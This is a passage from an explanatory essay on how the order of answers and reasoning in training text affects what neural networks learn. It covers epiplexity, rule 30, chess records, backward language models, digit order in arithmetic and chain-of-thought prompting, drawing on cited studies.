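A long run of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts the flips better than a very short one that gives every sequence the same probability. A run of alternating zeros and ones is low in both. Prose and computer code have many regularities, so a longer program that encodes them reduces the loss by more than its extra length.

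The time limit matters most for data that only looks random. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a secret seed of, say, 100 bits into a million bits that no fast program can tell apart from coin flips. A predictor with no time limit could try every seed, so the output has at most 100 bits of entropy for that predictor. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for a fast predictor, the output has almost a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

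They also prove that order matters. Their proof assumes a one-way function, in the strict sense that no fast program can recover the input from the output with more than a negligible chance of success. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though much of cryptography assumes that they do. If every output also comes from exactly one input of the same length, the function is a one-way permutation. Let *X* be a random string of *n* bits and *Y* the output of a one-way permutation on *X*. Their Theorem 13 states that for any constant *c*, once *n* is large enough,

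$$H_{\text{poly}}(Y) + H_{\text{poly}}(X \mid Y) > H_{\text{poly}}(X) + H_{\text{poly}}(Y \mid X) + c \log_2 n$$

The subscript means that the predictor's running time may grow only as a fixed power of *n*.

Of the four terms, *H*(*X*) and *H*(*Y*) nearly cancel, because both strings look uniformly random when read first, so each term is about *n* bits. A predictor that has read *X* can compute *Y*, so *H*(*Y* | *X*) is close to zero. That leaves *H*(*X* | *Y*). If a fast predictor gave the true input a high enough average probability, sampling guesses from its probabilities would recover the input fairly often, which would contradict the assumption that the function is one-way. The average probability must therefore be tiny, which makes *H*(*X* | *Y*) large.

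The theorem guarantees only a modest gap. When *n* is 1,000, log₂ *n* is about 10, while a predictor with no information about *X* would have a loss of 1,000 bits. The same argument guarantees a larger gap for a function that is harder to invert. Finzi and colleagues also show that any fast model that predicts well in the easy direction must violate Bayes' theorem, because it gives the same pair different probabilities depending on the order in which the pair is read.

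### Long computations and inversions

To test this on a network, Finzi and colleagues used a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each on or off and all update together at every step. Under the rule they chose, called rule 30, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. If *l*, *c* and *r* are the current states of the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, the new state is

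$$c' = l \oplus (c \lor r)$$

where ∨ means "or" and ⊕ means "one or the other but not both". The row wraps around into a ring. A network read a random row and predicted the row eight steps later, or read the later row and predicted the original. In the forward direction, its loss reached the theoretical minimum. In the reverse direction, a gap remained as the row grew longer.

An ordinary program can undo eight steps of rule 30, although Finzi and colleagues describe it as a function believed to be one-way. Rearranging the formula gives *l* = *c′* ⊕ (*c* ∨ *r*). Given the later row and a guess at two neighbouring cells of the earlier one, the program can work out the other cells one at a time, moving left around the ring, and then check whether the last cells agree with the guess. There are only four possible guesses, so each row has at most four predecessors, and eight steps back there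 are at most 4⁸, or 65,536, possible starting rows. The theorem doesn't apply here, and the gap shows that this network either did not learn such a procedure or lacked the capacity to carry it out.

Another experiment with rule 30 separates the difficulty of inverting a computation from the difficulty of doing many steps. Networks with at most nine layers read a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. They made no progress, although the task involves no inversion and a person could do it on squared paper by updating about 3,000 cells. The starting row completely determines the result, and each step is easy, but there are too many steps for the networks to do before they have to predict the result.

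An answer such as "Thursday" often presents this difficulty, and writing the steps before the answer solves it. A network could learn eight steps of rule 30, so it could probably predict the 48th row if the text also gave every eighth row before it.

When the list puts the product first, the difficulty comes after the product, because the predictor has to work back from "2021" to the primes that were multiplied to give it. It has nothing to derive before predicting "2021", since the earlier text doesn't determine that number. In Theorem 13, too, all the guaranteed extra loss falls on the text after the conclusion. These results show that order can matter a great deal to a predictor with limited computation, but they are not evidence that predicting an answer teaches a network to derive it silently.

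The question "Which two primes multiply to 2021?" has only one answer, but the predictor has to factor 2021 to find it.

Networks can learn small amounts of inversion. In another experiment by Finzi and colleagues, a network read a row of 32 cells with the first few missing, then predicted the row four steps later, one cell at a time. Each cell of the later row gave it some evidence about the missing ones. With *h* cells missing, the loss fell to *h* bits, the lowest possible value, for every *h* from zero to five, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with *h*. Finzi and colleagues point out that one would expect this if the network tried all 2ʰ ways of filling in the missing cells and eliminated those that conflicted with the cells it had read so far.

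That would be a small case of the internal search described in the sixth claim. However, the evidence is indirect because it comes from how much training the network needed, not from examining what the network computes.

### Chess games with the final position first

A harder order can also change how much a network learns. Testing this requires an estimate of epiplexity, and nobody can search through every possible program. Finzi and colleagues therefore train neural networks and estimate how much information ends up in them. The simpler of their two methods adds up how far the loss on each new batch of data was above the final loss:

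$$|P| \approx \sum_{i} \left( \text{loss on batch } i \text{ at the time} - \text{loss on batch } i \text{ after training} \right)$$

The table applies this to made-up losses from three networks, assuming each finished network would have the same loss on every batch.

| Data | Loss on five successive batches | Estimated structure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 0 |
| Simple | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 |
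| Complex | 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10 |

The network trained on complex data finishes with a higher loss than the one trained on simple data, but it has learned more. The difference in learning would be much larger over thousands of batches, because a network learns nothing more from the simple data after the first batch.

This method is only a rough guide. The more rigorous one trains a second network on text that the first generates, then adds up how much their predictions differ at each step. It takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simple method usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. Both work better for comparing datasets than for steering training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither naturally provides a low-compute signal on each batch that training could directly increase.

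For the chess experiment, Finzi and colleagues took games from the website Lichess and wrote each one in two ways, once with the moves before the final board position and once with the position first. A program can get from the moves to the position by playing them out. Getting from the position to the moves requires working out how the game might have reached it, and usually many games could have. The networks had 1 million to 160 million parameters and trained on about 5 billion characters.

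Both the time-bounded entropy and the epiplexity were higher when the position came first. The networks predicted worse but, as measured by epiplexity, learned more. With little computation, the gap between the two orders disappeared, probably because small networks picked up only surface patterns that both versions share.

Finzi and colleagues then took two 10-million-parameter networks, one trained on each order, and fine-tuned them on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two were about equally accurate at finding the best continuation in difficult chess puzzles. In the other task, the networks judged which side stood better, and by how much, by placing a position in one of nine bands based on scores from the chess program Stockfish. The network that had trained with the position first was clearly more accurate at this. Finzi and colleagues suggest that it had formed a richer internal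 picture of the board to infer the moves, and that this picture also helped it judge positions.

Practice with the task format may also explain some of the position-first network's advantage. Each example in the judging task started with a position, followed by the band. The position-first network had spent its whole training reading positions and predicting what came next, while the moves-first network had only produced a position at the end of a game. The advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which consisted of sequences of moves that both networks had seen throughout training.

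Finzi and colleagues caution that higher epiplexity does not guarantee better performance on any particular task, and the puzzle result is consistent with this. Epiplexity measures how much structure a network has learned, and that structure may be irrelevant to the task.

Chess also belongs with the product-first list. No question comes before the final position, so the network has nothing to derive it from, and the hard part is inferring the moves from the position. The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn more from the same records when the result comes first. It is much less relevant to whether a network learns to work out an answer before reading the solution.

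### Reading text backwards

These experiments all used formal data. Claude Shannon ran a similar test on ordinary English in 1951, asking people to guess either the next letter of a text or the previous one. He noted that the entropy is the same in both directions. His subjects found guessing backwards much harder, but their scores were only slightly worse.

Papadopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models. They trained pairs of networks from scratch on web text. Both networks in a pair had the same design, settings and data, but one predicted the next token, while the other read the text from the end and predicted the previous token. The table shows how much higher the backward network's loss was.

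| Parameters | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | +0.15% |
| 55.6 million | +0.26% | +1.64% |
| 162 million | +0.49% | +2.07% |
| 405 million | +0.76% | +2.65% |

For the largest networks in the table, the difference is about 0.03 bits per token in English and 0.11 in French. Over 256 tokens, the longest passage these networks could process, it adds up to about 8 bits in English and 27 in French.

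The effect is small but consistent. At 405 million parameters, the forward network did better in all eleven languages that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried. In German, Turkish, Finnish and Vietnamese, the gap was wider at 1.6 billion parameters, reaching 2.81% in Vietnamese. In English and French, the gap also grew as the networks read longer passages, from 16 tokens up to 512, which suggests that it depends on connections between distant parts of a text. GRUs and LSTMs, two older kinds of network, showed the same pattern at their larger sizes.

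The tokenizer might have caused the gap, because it learns how to divide text into tokens from text in its normal order. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a new tokenizer on reversed text, and the gap hardly changed.

They suggest that language may be easier to predict forwards for the same reason that some calculations are easier than their inverses. Suppose a message has four bits, *x*₁ to *x*₄, and each bit after the first goes out combined with the one before it:

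$$y_1 = x_1, \quad y_2 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad y_3 = x_2 \oplus x_3, \quad y_4 = x_3 \oplus x_4$$

Each *y* depends on at most two of the *x*'s, but recovering *x*₄ requires all four *y*'s: *x*₄ = *y*₁ ⊕ *y*₂ ⊕ *y*₃ ⊕ *y*₄. If a calculation has few dependencies, its inverse usually has more. In tests on artificial data of this kind, networks more easily learned calculations with fewer dependencies.

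Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that people can teach each other new ways of using language only if these are simple to learn in the direction people speak. Over time this would favour language that is simple forwards and more complicated backwards. The idea is plausible, but their experiments on artificial data don't show that it explains the gap in English or French.

A later paper on reversed text, *LEDOM* (2025), reports a similar result. Its language model, which reads from right to left, learned more slowly than its forward counterpart and ended with a higher training loss. The paper attributes this to the context on a token's left leaving less uncertainty about it, on average, than the context on its right. That can't be the reason, because by the chain rule the uncertainties of the tokens in a whole passage add up to the same total in both directions, so their averages are also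 equal. The minimum loss is therefore the same for both models, and the right-to-left model must have ended further from it.

*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) centers on a proof that a true probability distribution gives the same perplexity in any order of prediction. It also claims to correct errors in earlier comparisons. Papadopoulos and colleagues start from the same equality, but their finding concerns trained networks, whose probabilities only approximate the true ones, so the proof doesn't refute it.

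A third paper, *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), argues that the training loss does not depend on direction even though language has one. It measures direction by how much the statistics of a text differ from those of the same text in reverse. But such a difference isn't enough to make one direction harder to predict. The sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 looks different backwards but is just as easy to continue. Prediction is harder in one direction only if the two directions also differ in how hard they are to compute or learn.

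Reversing a whole text is also a poor substitute for moving its conclusion. It puts the words of every sentence in an order nobody writes, and it puts the reasons before the conclusion in texts that stated the conclusion first. A backward network might well have an advantage on an answer followed by its explanation, since it reads the explanation first. Papadopoulos and colleagues report averages over all kinds of web text, which could hide such an advantage. A more direct test would move only the answer and leave each sentence as it is.

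## Which digit of a sum comes first

Addition allows that kind of test on a small scale. An experimenter can write the answer to 128 + 367 as 495, or backwards as 594, without changing the rest of the text. Researchers call the usual order plain and the backwards order reversed.

A sum written with its digits in the usual order gives its conclusion before its reasons. In 128 + 367 = 495, someone adding on paper works out the 4 last, but a network has to predict it first. The hundreds digits, 1 and 3, add to 4, which is the right digit only if nothing carries over from the tens. The units add to 15 and carry 1 into the tens, where 2 + 6 + 1 makes 9, so nothing carries into the hundreds. If the first number were 138, the carry from the units would bring the tens to 10 and the answer would be 505, so its first digit would depend on the last digits of both numbers.

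In reversed order, the network adds 8 and 7 and predicts 5, then adds 2, 6 and the carried 1 and predicts 9, then adds 1 and 3 and predicts 4. The text never shows the carry, but the network can recover it from the previous column, where a 5 under 8 + 7 means the sum passed 10.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, state this contrast as two lemmas about adding two *n*-digit numbers.

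By Lemma 1, an algorithm that outputs the most significant digit first must have access to every digit of both numbers before it outputs anything. To prove this, suppose the algorithm ignores one digit of the first number. Let the second number be all nines and the first be all zeros except perhaps at the ignored digit. If that digit is 0, the sum is all nines. If it is 1, the sum has an extra 1 at the front, as in 999 + 010 = 1009. The algorithm outputs the same first digit in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

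Lemma 2 says that an algorithm that outputs the least significant digit first needs only three inputs at each place *i*: the two digits there, *a* and *b*, and the carry *c* from the place before. This is the method taught in school. The carry starts at zero, and at each place

$$s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{a_i + b_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where *s* is the digit of the sum and the brackets mean rounding down.

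### How far down the carry reaches

Lemma 1 applies to an algorithm that gets every sum right. Training lowers the average loss, so typical sums matter more than the hardest ones, and typical sums are much easier.

A column always carries when its two digits add to 10 or more, and never when they add to 8 or less. When they add to 9, it carries only if it receives a carry from the column below. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add to 9, so with random digits the chance that a carry is still undetermined after checking *k* lower places is 0.1 to the power *k*. In long numbers, half of all columns receive a carry, so a predictor that ignores the lower places has a loss of one bit when predicting whether a column receives one.

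| Lower places examined | Chance that the carry is still undetermined | Average loss on the carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 bits |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 bits |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.001 bits |

Examining the first lower place reduces uncertainty about the digit by 0.9 bits, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. Longer numbers can have longer chains of carries, but the incentive to follow a chain shrinks tenfold with each place.

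A predictor that looks only one place down, and guesses "no carry" whenever that column adds to 9, gets 91% of three-digit sums entirely right. It gets the hundreds digit wrong when the tens add to 9 and the units carry, which happens 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5% of the time. It gets the thousands digit wrong just under 5% of the time. The two errors sometimes occur in the same sum, and exactly 9% of sums contain at least one. No other predictor that looks only one place down can do better, because a carry into a column that adds to 9 is always slightly less likely than no carry.

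*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that large language models add in roughly this way, looking one digit ahead when they generate each digit of a sum. It works out the highest accuracy this rule allows, which falls as the number of addends grows. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to 3, so a column total that ends in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the outgoing carry undetermined. That happens 30% of the time, compared with 10% for two numbers. Each further digit of lookahead divides the chance by ten.

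### Reversed digits in a small network

Lee and colleagues trained networks from scratch on sums of two numbers with up to three digits. They used NanoGPT, a small open-source version of the GPT design, with six layers and 10.6 million parameters, and made each character a token. The training set held 10,000 of the million or so possible sums, including all the one-digit sums and equal numbers of sums with zero, one, two and three carries. They tested the networks on 10,000 random sums outside the training set.

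The network trained on plain order got 87.18% of the sums right, and the one trained on reversed order got 99.97%. With fewer examples, the reversed network improved abruptly at around 2,500, going from hardly being able to add at 1,000 to adding almost perfectly at 4,000. The plain network levelled off at a little over 85%.

Lee and colleagues connect the sudden rise to the known problem of filling in a table from some of its entries. Given 12 + 30 = 42, 12 + 31 = 43 and 15 + 30 = 45, the pattern of the table determines 15 + 31, and once enough entries are known, the rest follow all at once. An algorithm that fills in two-digit addition tables this way needed about 1,500 entries, the same number at which the network learned two-digit addition. But the networks did more than fill in a table, because they could also add numbers that never appeared in training. The algorithm can't do this,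 since the rows for those numbers are empty.

The comparison between plain and reversed order was uneven because every reversed example had a dollar sign at each end and the plain examples had none. An appendix reports that adding dollar signs to the plain examples raised accuracy from 88.17% to 97.76%. Padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length had almost the same effect. So most of the 13-point gap came from the dollar signs and only about two points from the order of the digits, although the plain network still needed more examples when both formats had dollar signs.

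It isn't clear why the dollar signs helped as much as padding did. Padding fixes the length of the answer, so a network working in plain order no longer has to decide whether the first digit stands for hundreds or thousands. The network still has to decide this when dollar signs are used instead.

The 97.76% accuracy of the network with dollar signs is better evidence of silent derivation than the original network's 87%. A predictor that looks only one place down could reach 91%, which is more than the original network achieved but less than the improved one did. The improved network had seen only about 1% of the possible sums, so it can't have recalled most of the answers. A small network trained only on questions and answers therefore learned to work out a carry across at least two columns before it produced the first digit. In terms of the six claims, the training found the derivation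 and the forward pass had room for it.

Writing out the steps further reduced the number of examples needed for perfect accuracy. Reversed order took more than 4,000 examples. When each example listed the digit and the carry for every column before giving the sum, 2,000 were enough, and with a longer explanation of each step, 1,000 were enough. But these examples were 64 and 281 characters long, compared with 15 for reversed order, so reversed order needed the least text overall.

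In one variation, Lee and colleagues replaced the digits and carries in the written steps with random ones and left the final sum correct, in plain order. The networks needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy. The random steps contained no information about the answer, so the networks must have worked it out internally, though the steps still gave them several dozen extra forward passes in which to do it.

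Written steps can also state a conclusion before its reasons. Lee and colleagues compared two layouts for subtraction. One worked through the columns and dealt with a negative result at the end, while the other began by stating which number was larger. The second layout gave considerably worse results, and most of the errors were in that opening statement.

### Four numbers instead of two

Three years later, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Shattered Compositionality*, where the network learned faster from plain order. They also used a NanoGPT network with 10.6 million parameters, but trained it on a million examples of adding four numbers of up to three digits, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740.

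In both orders, the network learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units. In reversed order, it therefore learned the units last even though it had to predict them first. In plain order, it mastered the tens after about 25,000 training steps and the units after about 40,000.

This order stayed the same when Zhao and colleagues reversed the digits of the input numbers, scrambled the digits of the answer in two other ways, changed the random seed, used a network ten times larger, or fine-tuned Pythia-1B, a model already trained on general text. With two other ways of encoding token positions, the network learned the top three digits in the same order but never learned the units digit, even after two million steps.

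The network's wrong answers clustered around the correct total from early in training, and the typical error shrank from hundreds to tens and then to a few units. The network behaved as if it were estimating the total with increasing precision, although its training treated the digits as unrelated symbols.

Zhao and colleagues then replaced the thousands digit of each answer in the reversed format with a random digit from 0 to 3. After hundreds of thousands of training steps, the network was still guessing at the hundreds, tens and units. The random digit came after these digits in the text, so it could not have misled the network while it was predicting them. The failure had to come from what the network did or did not learn about the thousands digit.

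To rule out the possibility that random targets also disrupt training simply by adding noise, Zhao and colleagues restored the correct thousands digit and removed it from the loss, so the network's predictions of that digit did not affect training. After 800,000 steps, the error rate on each of the other three digits was still about 90%, the same as guessing. The network did not learn even the units digit, which depends on only four digits of the question.

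This result is surprising for the argument about conclusion-first text, because Lemma 2 suggests that a network should learn the easy local steps first and combine them into the leading digit later. In this experiment, practice at predicting the leading digit made the local steps learnable. The network benefited from that practice even in reversed order, so the result shows the value of including the overall size of the answer among the training targets, wherever it appears in the text.

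However, the network did not always have to learn one digit before it could learn the next. With the digits in reversed order, it still learned the units when the tens were random. In plain order, it still learned the tens and units when the hundreds were random, but it needed about 125,000 steps for the tens and 200,000 for the units, five times as many as usual.

### Why a network might learn the top digit first

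Zhao and colleagues explain the sequence with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For an input digit *X* and an output digit *Y*,

$$I(X; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where *H* is the entropy, as before.

Suppose we know only that one of the numbers in a sum ends in 8. Every final digit of the sum is still equally likely, because the other numbers can end in anything, so the mutual information between that 8 and the sum's final digit is zero. But if one of the numbers starts with 9, the total is probably larger than average, so a network can begin to predict the sum's top digit from one input digit at a time.

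Write *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ for the digits of one of the four numbers and *e*₀*e*₁*e*₂*e*₃ for the digits of the sum, both from the most significant down. For random digits, Zhao and colleagues prove that

$$I(a_1; e_0) > 0, \qquad I(a_i; e_j) = 0 \ \text{ for } j > 0, \qquad I(a_i; e_i \mid c_{i-1}) > 0$$

where the *c* in the last expression is the carry out of column *i*. Once a predictor knows the carry, single digits become informative. This is easiest to see with two numbers, one of which ends in 8. If the units column did not carry, the other number must end in 0 or 1, so the sum ends in 8 or 9. If it did carry, the sum ends in a digit from 0 to 7.

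On this account, the network first learns the only correlation detectable at the start. As it learns to predict the top digit well, it learns to represent carries, which make the next digit down partly predictable, and the process repeats for each lower digit. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly the network's predictions depended on each input digit during training, and found that the dependence rose to its expected level at about the times the loss dropped. This timing fits the account but doesn't prove it, because the measurements don't show whether or how the network represents carries.

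The account also suggests why plain order might be faster, though the experiments don't test this directly. In plain order, the higher digits are hard to predict without working out the carries, but once they are in the text, they reveal those carries in time to make the lower digits easier to learn. After reading "128 + 367 = 49", a network can infer that the units carried, because 2 and 6 make 8 but the tens digit is 9. In reversed order, it has no such clue before it has to predict the units.

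Multiplication also fits this account. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to multiply a number of up to 40 digits by a single digit. The networks learned the units digit early, while also learning from the top digit downwards. The units digit of a product, unlike that of a sum, correlates with individual input digits. For example, if either factor is even, the product is even.

### Which difference between the experiments matters

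The experiments of Lee and Zhao differ in how many numbers the network adds, how many examples it trains on and how those examples are formatted. *Training LLMs Beyond Next Token Prediction* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) falls between them. It reports training a small GPT-style network from scratch to add two three-digit numbers, using nine tenths of all possible sums. Every answer was padded to four digits, and the network was tested with all 24 possible orders of those digits. Reversed order did best, with 99.99%, while plain order came 18th, with 85.09%.

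| | Lee and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers added | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Training examples | 10,000 | about 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Presentation in plain order | No padding or dollar signs | Answer padded to four digits | One sum per sequence |
| Order learned faster | Reversed | Reversed | Plain |

Yang's result makes it unlikely that a large number of examples favours plain order by itself, because Yang's network had nearly as many as Zhao's. The missing dollar signs are also unlikely to be the only reason plain order was slower in Lee's experiment, because Yang's plain and reversed answers had the same format.

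The most plausible remaining difference is the number of addends. To predict the units digit of a two-number sum, a network can learn the results for 100 pairs of digits. With four numbers, there are 10,000 combinations, and no single digit gives any hint of the answer. In reversed order, the network doesn't have to anticipate carries, but the units digit is no easier to predict, and the network must predict it first, before it has any clue about the carry.

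Zhao and colleagues tested part of this by also training networks on two-number sums. These networks learned the high digits first too, in both formats. The order stayed the same when many sums were packed into one stretch of text, as in Lee's experiment. But these tests don't resolve the conflict over which format a network learns faster. Comparing learning speed in both formats with two, three and four numbers, under otherwise identical settings, would settle it.

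There are also reasons to be cautious about Yang's 85%. They compared all the orders when the best one had levelled off, so a slower order may just have needed more training. They also used a learning rate one-twentieth of Zhao's, and such settings can affect which of two tasks looks harder.

### Searching for a good order

The 24-order experiment was part of a search for a general rule. Yang and colleagues propose starting with the output digit that has the highest mutual information with the question, then choosing among the remaining digits in the same way. This rule averaged 94.96% across six arithmetic tasks, compared with 86.29% for reversed order, 74.84% for plain order and 97.33% for the best order on each task.

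The name suggests the same explanation as Zhao's, but the two quantities behave almost oppositely. Yang and colleagues measure information with respect to the whole question, and in arithmetic the whole question determines every digit of the answer. The second term in the definition is therefore zero, which leaves

$$I(\text{question}; Y) = H(Y)$$

The rule puts the most evenly distributed digits first. The top digit of a two-number sum is 0 or 1 and has an entropy of about one bit, while the others have 3.32 bits each, so the rule puts the top digit last. Zhao's measure uses one input digit at a time and identifies the top digit as the one a network learns first. The two findings are compatible, because a digit that is easy to learn roughly may still be hard to get exactly right before the others are written.

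For multiplication, reversed order beat plain order but was not the best. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained from scratch.

| Task | Plain | Reversed | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | 85.09% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 70.15% | 95.35% | 98.22% |
| Three-digit multiplication | 71.43% | 88.15% | 99.66% |

The best order for two-digit multiplication was tens, hundreds, units, thousands. In all three tasks, the best order left the most significant digit until last. But for logarithms of numbers with up to four digits, the best order started with the leading digit, which is nearly always 3 and can be found by counting the number's digits.

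Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025), in *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, search for good orders without assuming a rule. They write the same examples in many orders, train a small network briefly on the mixture, and keep the orders with the lowest loss. The method relies on loss falling faster early in training for orders that are easier to learn. One run can compare about 10,000 orders, but a 20-digit answer has more than two billion billion, so the search first rearranges large blocks of the answer and then, for short answers, refines the order within each block.

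They developed the method on sequences in which each number depends on the one before. In one of these, the next output is the previous output plus a new input, or zero if that total is negative:

$$y_i = \max(x_i + y_{i-1},\, 0)$$

When a network writes the outputs forwards, each one takes a single small step. Writing them backwards means starting with the last output, which depends on the whole chain, and an output of zero doesn't show how far below zero the total fell. On sequences of 20 numbers, networks got 99.6% entirely right when writing forwards and 5.6% when writing backwards. The effect is much larger than in addition because, as in the carry calculation, a carry rarely travels far, while each number in this sequence often depends on many earlier ones.

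For multiplication, Sato and colleagues searched from a random set of orders and found reversed order for ten-digit products. A network trained on that order got every product right, compared with 72.9% in plain order. For 20-digit products, they again found reversed order, which gave 98.2% accuracy, compared with 9.7% in plain order.

The second discovery is less impressive than it sounds, because the search for the longer products started from orders that already had some structure. The search also tries every candidate back to front, so it can easily reach reversed order from anything close to plain order. When it started from random orders with 12-digit products, it found nothing better than plain order. It also failed on products longer than 20 digits, where even reversed order is so hard to learn that it shows no early advantage. The results do support the basic point that a network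 finds some orders easier from the very start of training, even if no one has told it which ones.

### Models that already know plain arithmetic

Digit order can matter much less in models already trained on text. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an open model trained on mathematical text, on a mixture of tasks. It scored 99.3% on three-digit addition in plain order and 99.8% in reversed order. On two-digit multiplication, it scored 94.1% in plain order and 95.4% in reversed order. The plain addition score is well above 91%, so this model was using digits more than one place down.

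Earlier models were more sensitive to digit order. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on 1,000 examples of each format. In the largest version, reversing the digits raised accuracy on addition from 34% to 80.9% but lowered it on subtraction from 84.8% to 66.0%. They suggest that the model had to unlearn the plain format before it could use the reversed one. That would explain the fall in subtraction, but not why accuracy on addition didn't fall too.

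Both results come from fine-tuning on arithmetic alone, so they are weak evidence of how much a model learns from the occasional sum in ordinary text. But they show that a disadvantage in a network trained from scratch can be absent in a model already trained on a lot of text in the harder order.

### What carries over to new numbers

A network that gets unseen sums right may still have learned something narrower than addition. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed 500 of the numbers below 1,000 entirely from the training set. The reversed network still added those numbers perfectly, and the plain network did about as well as before.

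Removing a single digit from one place was a harder test. The table shows accuracy on sums with a 5 in the given place, for networks trained with and without a 5 there.

| Place | Plain, 5 seen | Plain, 5 not seen | Reversed, 5 seen | Reversed, 5 not seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 87.50% | 76.70% | 99.90% | 66.00% |
| Tens | 88.65% | 78.50% | 99.95% | 94.20% |
| Hundreds | 91.80% | 83.45% | 100% | 85.45% |

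With no 5 in the units, the reversed network lost a third of its accuracy and fell behind the plain one. Reversed order may have led the network to learn each column as a table of results, while plain order led it to learn how large the numbers are, which would let it place 5 between 4 and 6. The hundreds show a smaller difference in the same direction, but the tens show the opposite, so this is only a hint that plain order, the harder of the two, teaches something more general.

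Networks trained in either format failed on numbers whose lengths were missing from their training. A plain network trained on numbers of up to seven digits could not add eight-digit ones. A reversed network trained on one-digit and three-digit numbers could not add two-digit or four-digit ones. Reversed order should in principle help, since the rule in Lemma 2 is the same at every place and a network that had learned it could apply it to numbers of any length.

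Written steps did not fix this. Given 8465 + 3541, a network trained on detailed steps for up to three digits began by copying 8465 as 846. Even when Lee and colleagues supplied all the correct steps, so that it only had to assemble the answer, it gave 1206 instead of 12006.

Reversed order has a better record in multiplication. Sato and colleagues credit Shen and colleagues with showing that networks generalise better to larger numbers when the product starts with its least significant digit. Shen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 network on 300,000 products of numbers with up to five digits, and it was almost perfect in reversed order and much worse in plain order. But when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on products of two numbers with three to eight digits each, accuracy fell sharply with length in every order they tried, and every order failed at the longest lengths.

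## Answers followed by explanations

An experimenter can study order in prose by placing a whole explanation before or after the answer. If a model answers the Tuesday problem with "Thursday" and then writes that fourteen weeks make 98 days, the explanation comes too late to help it reach the answer.

But an explanation can matter in two other ways. If the user asks for one, the request is in the prompt before the model answers, so it can affect the answer even if the user stops the model before it explains anything. Developers can also train a model on answers followed by explanations. The loss on the explanation then changes the same weights that the model uses to produce answers.

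### How the loss on an explanation reaches the answer

The training effect depends on attention, the operation that passes information between positions in a text. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers at every position: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. To update position *t*, it compares that position's query with the keys at *t* and at every earlier position, then takes a weighted average of the values:

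$$a_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{ts}\, v_s, \qquad w_{ts} = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{r \le t} e^{q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d}}}$$

Here *d* is the length of each query and key. A closer match between a query and a key gives that key's value more weight. The sum stops at *t*, so information can flow only from earlier positions to later ones.

In training, errors in predicting later words also change how the network processes earlier ones. Suppose the network has read the Tuesday question and its answer, and gives a low probability to "Fourteen", the first word of the explanation. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights that contributed to this prediction, including those that produced the keys and values at the question's tokens, which the network used to predict "Fourteen". The adjustment therefore changes what the network computes while it reads the question, before it predicts the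 answer, "Thursday".

Over many such examples, the network could learn to work out, by the time it reaches the question mark, that 100 days are fourteen weeks and two days. Only the remainder of two days helps it predict "Thursday". If the network finds that remainder in an early enough layer, later layers can use it to count on from Tuesday, so training on the explanation would have improved the answer.

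In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine (2024) introduced the term pre-caching for computing information at an earlier position that is useful only for predicting later tokens. Working out the fourteen at the question mark would be pre-caching. Working out the two would be an example of what they called breadcrumbs, because the network needs it for the next token and the explanation can reuse it.

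To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained networks in which the loss on a token could not change the computation at earlier positions. A network that relies on pre-caching should perform worse under this restriction. They found clear evidence of pre-caching on artificial data designed to reward it. On ordinary language, the results looked more like breadcrumbs, although pre-caching increased with model size.

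Even a network capable of pre-caching might not use it here. When it predicts the explanation, it has already read "Thursday", and it runs another forward pass for each word. It can then divide 100 by 7, or get the remainder of two by counting from Tuesday to Thursday. The loss on the explanation rewards an early derivation only if it improves the prediction more than this later computation does.

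### Asking for an explanation

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the paper that made chain of thought popular, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested explanations placed before the answer and after it. They gave each model eight solved problems to imitate, with the steps written before the answers. This more than doubled the score of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, on the GSM8K set of school word problems.

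"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tests whether the reasoning steps in a prompt's solved examples help only by making relevant knowledge easier for the model to access. If so, the examples should help just as much with the steps placed after the answers. With this order, PaLM and a smaller Google model, LaMDA, did about as well as they had with no steps.

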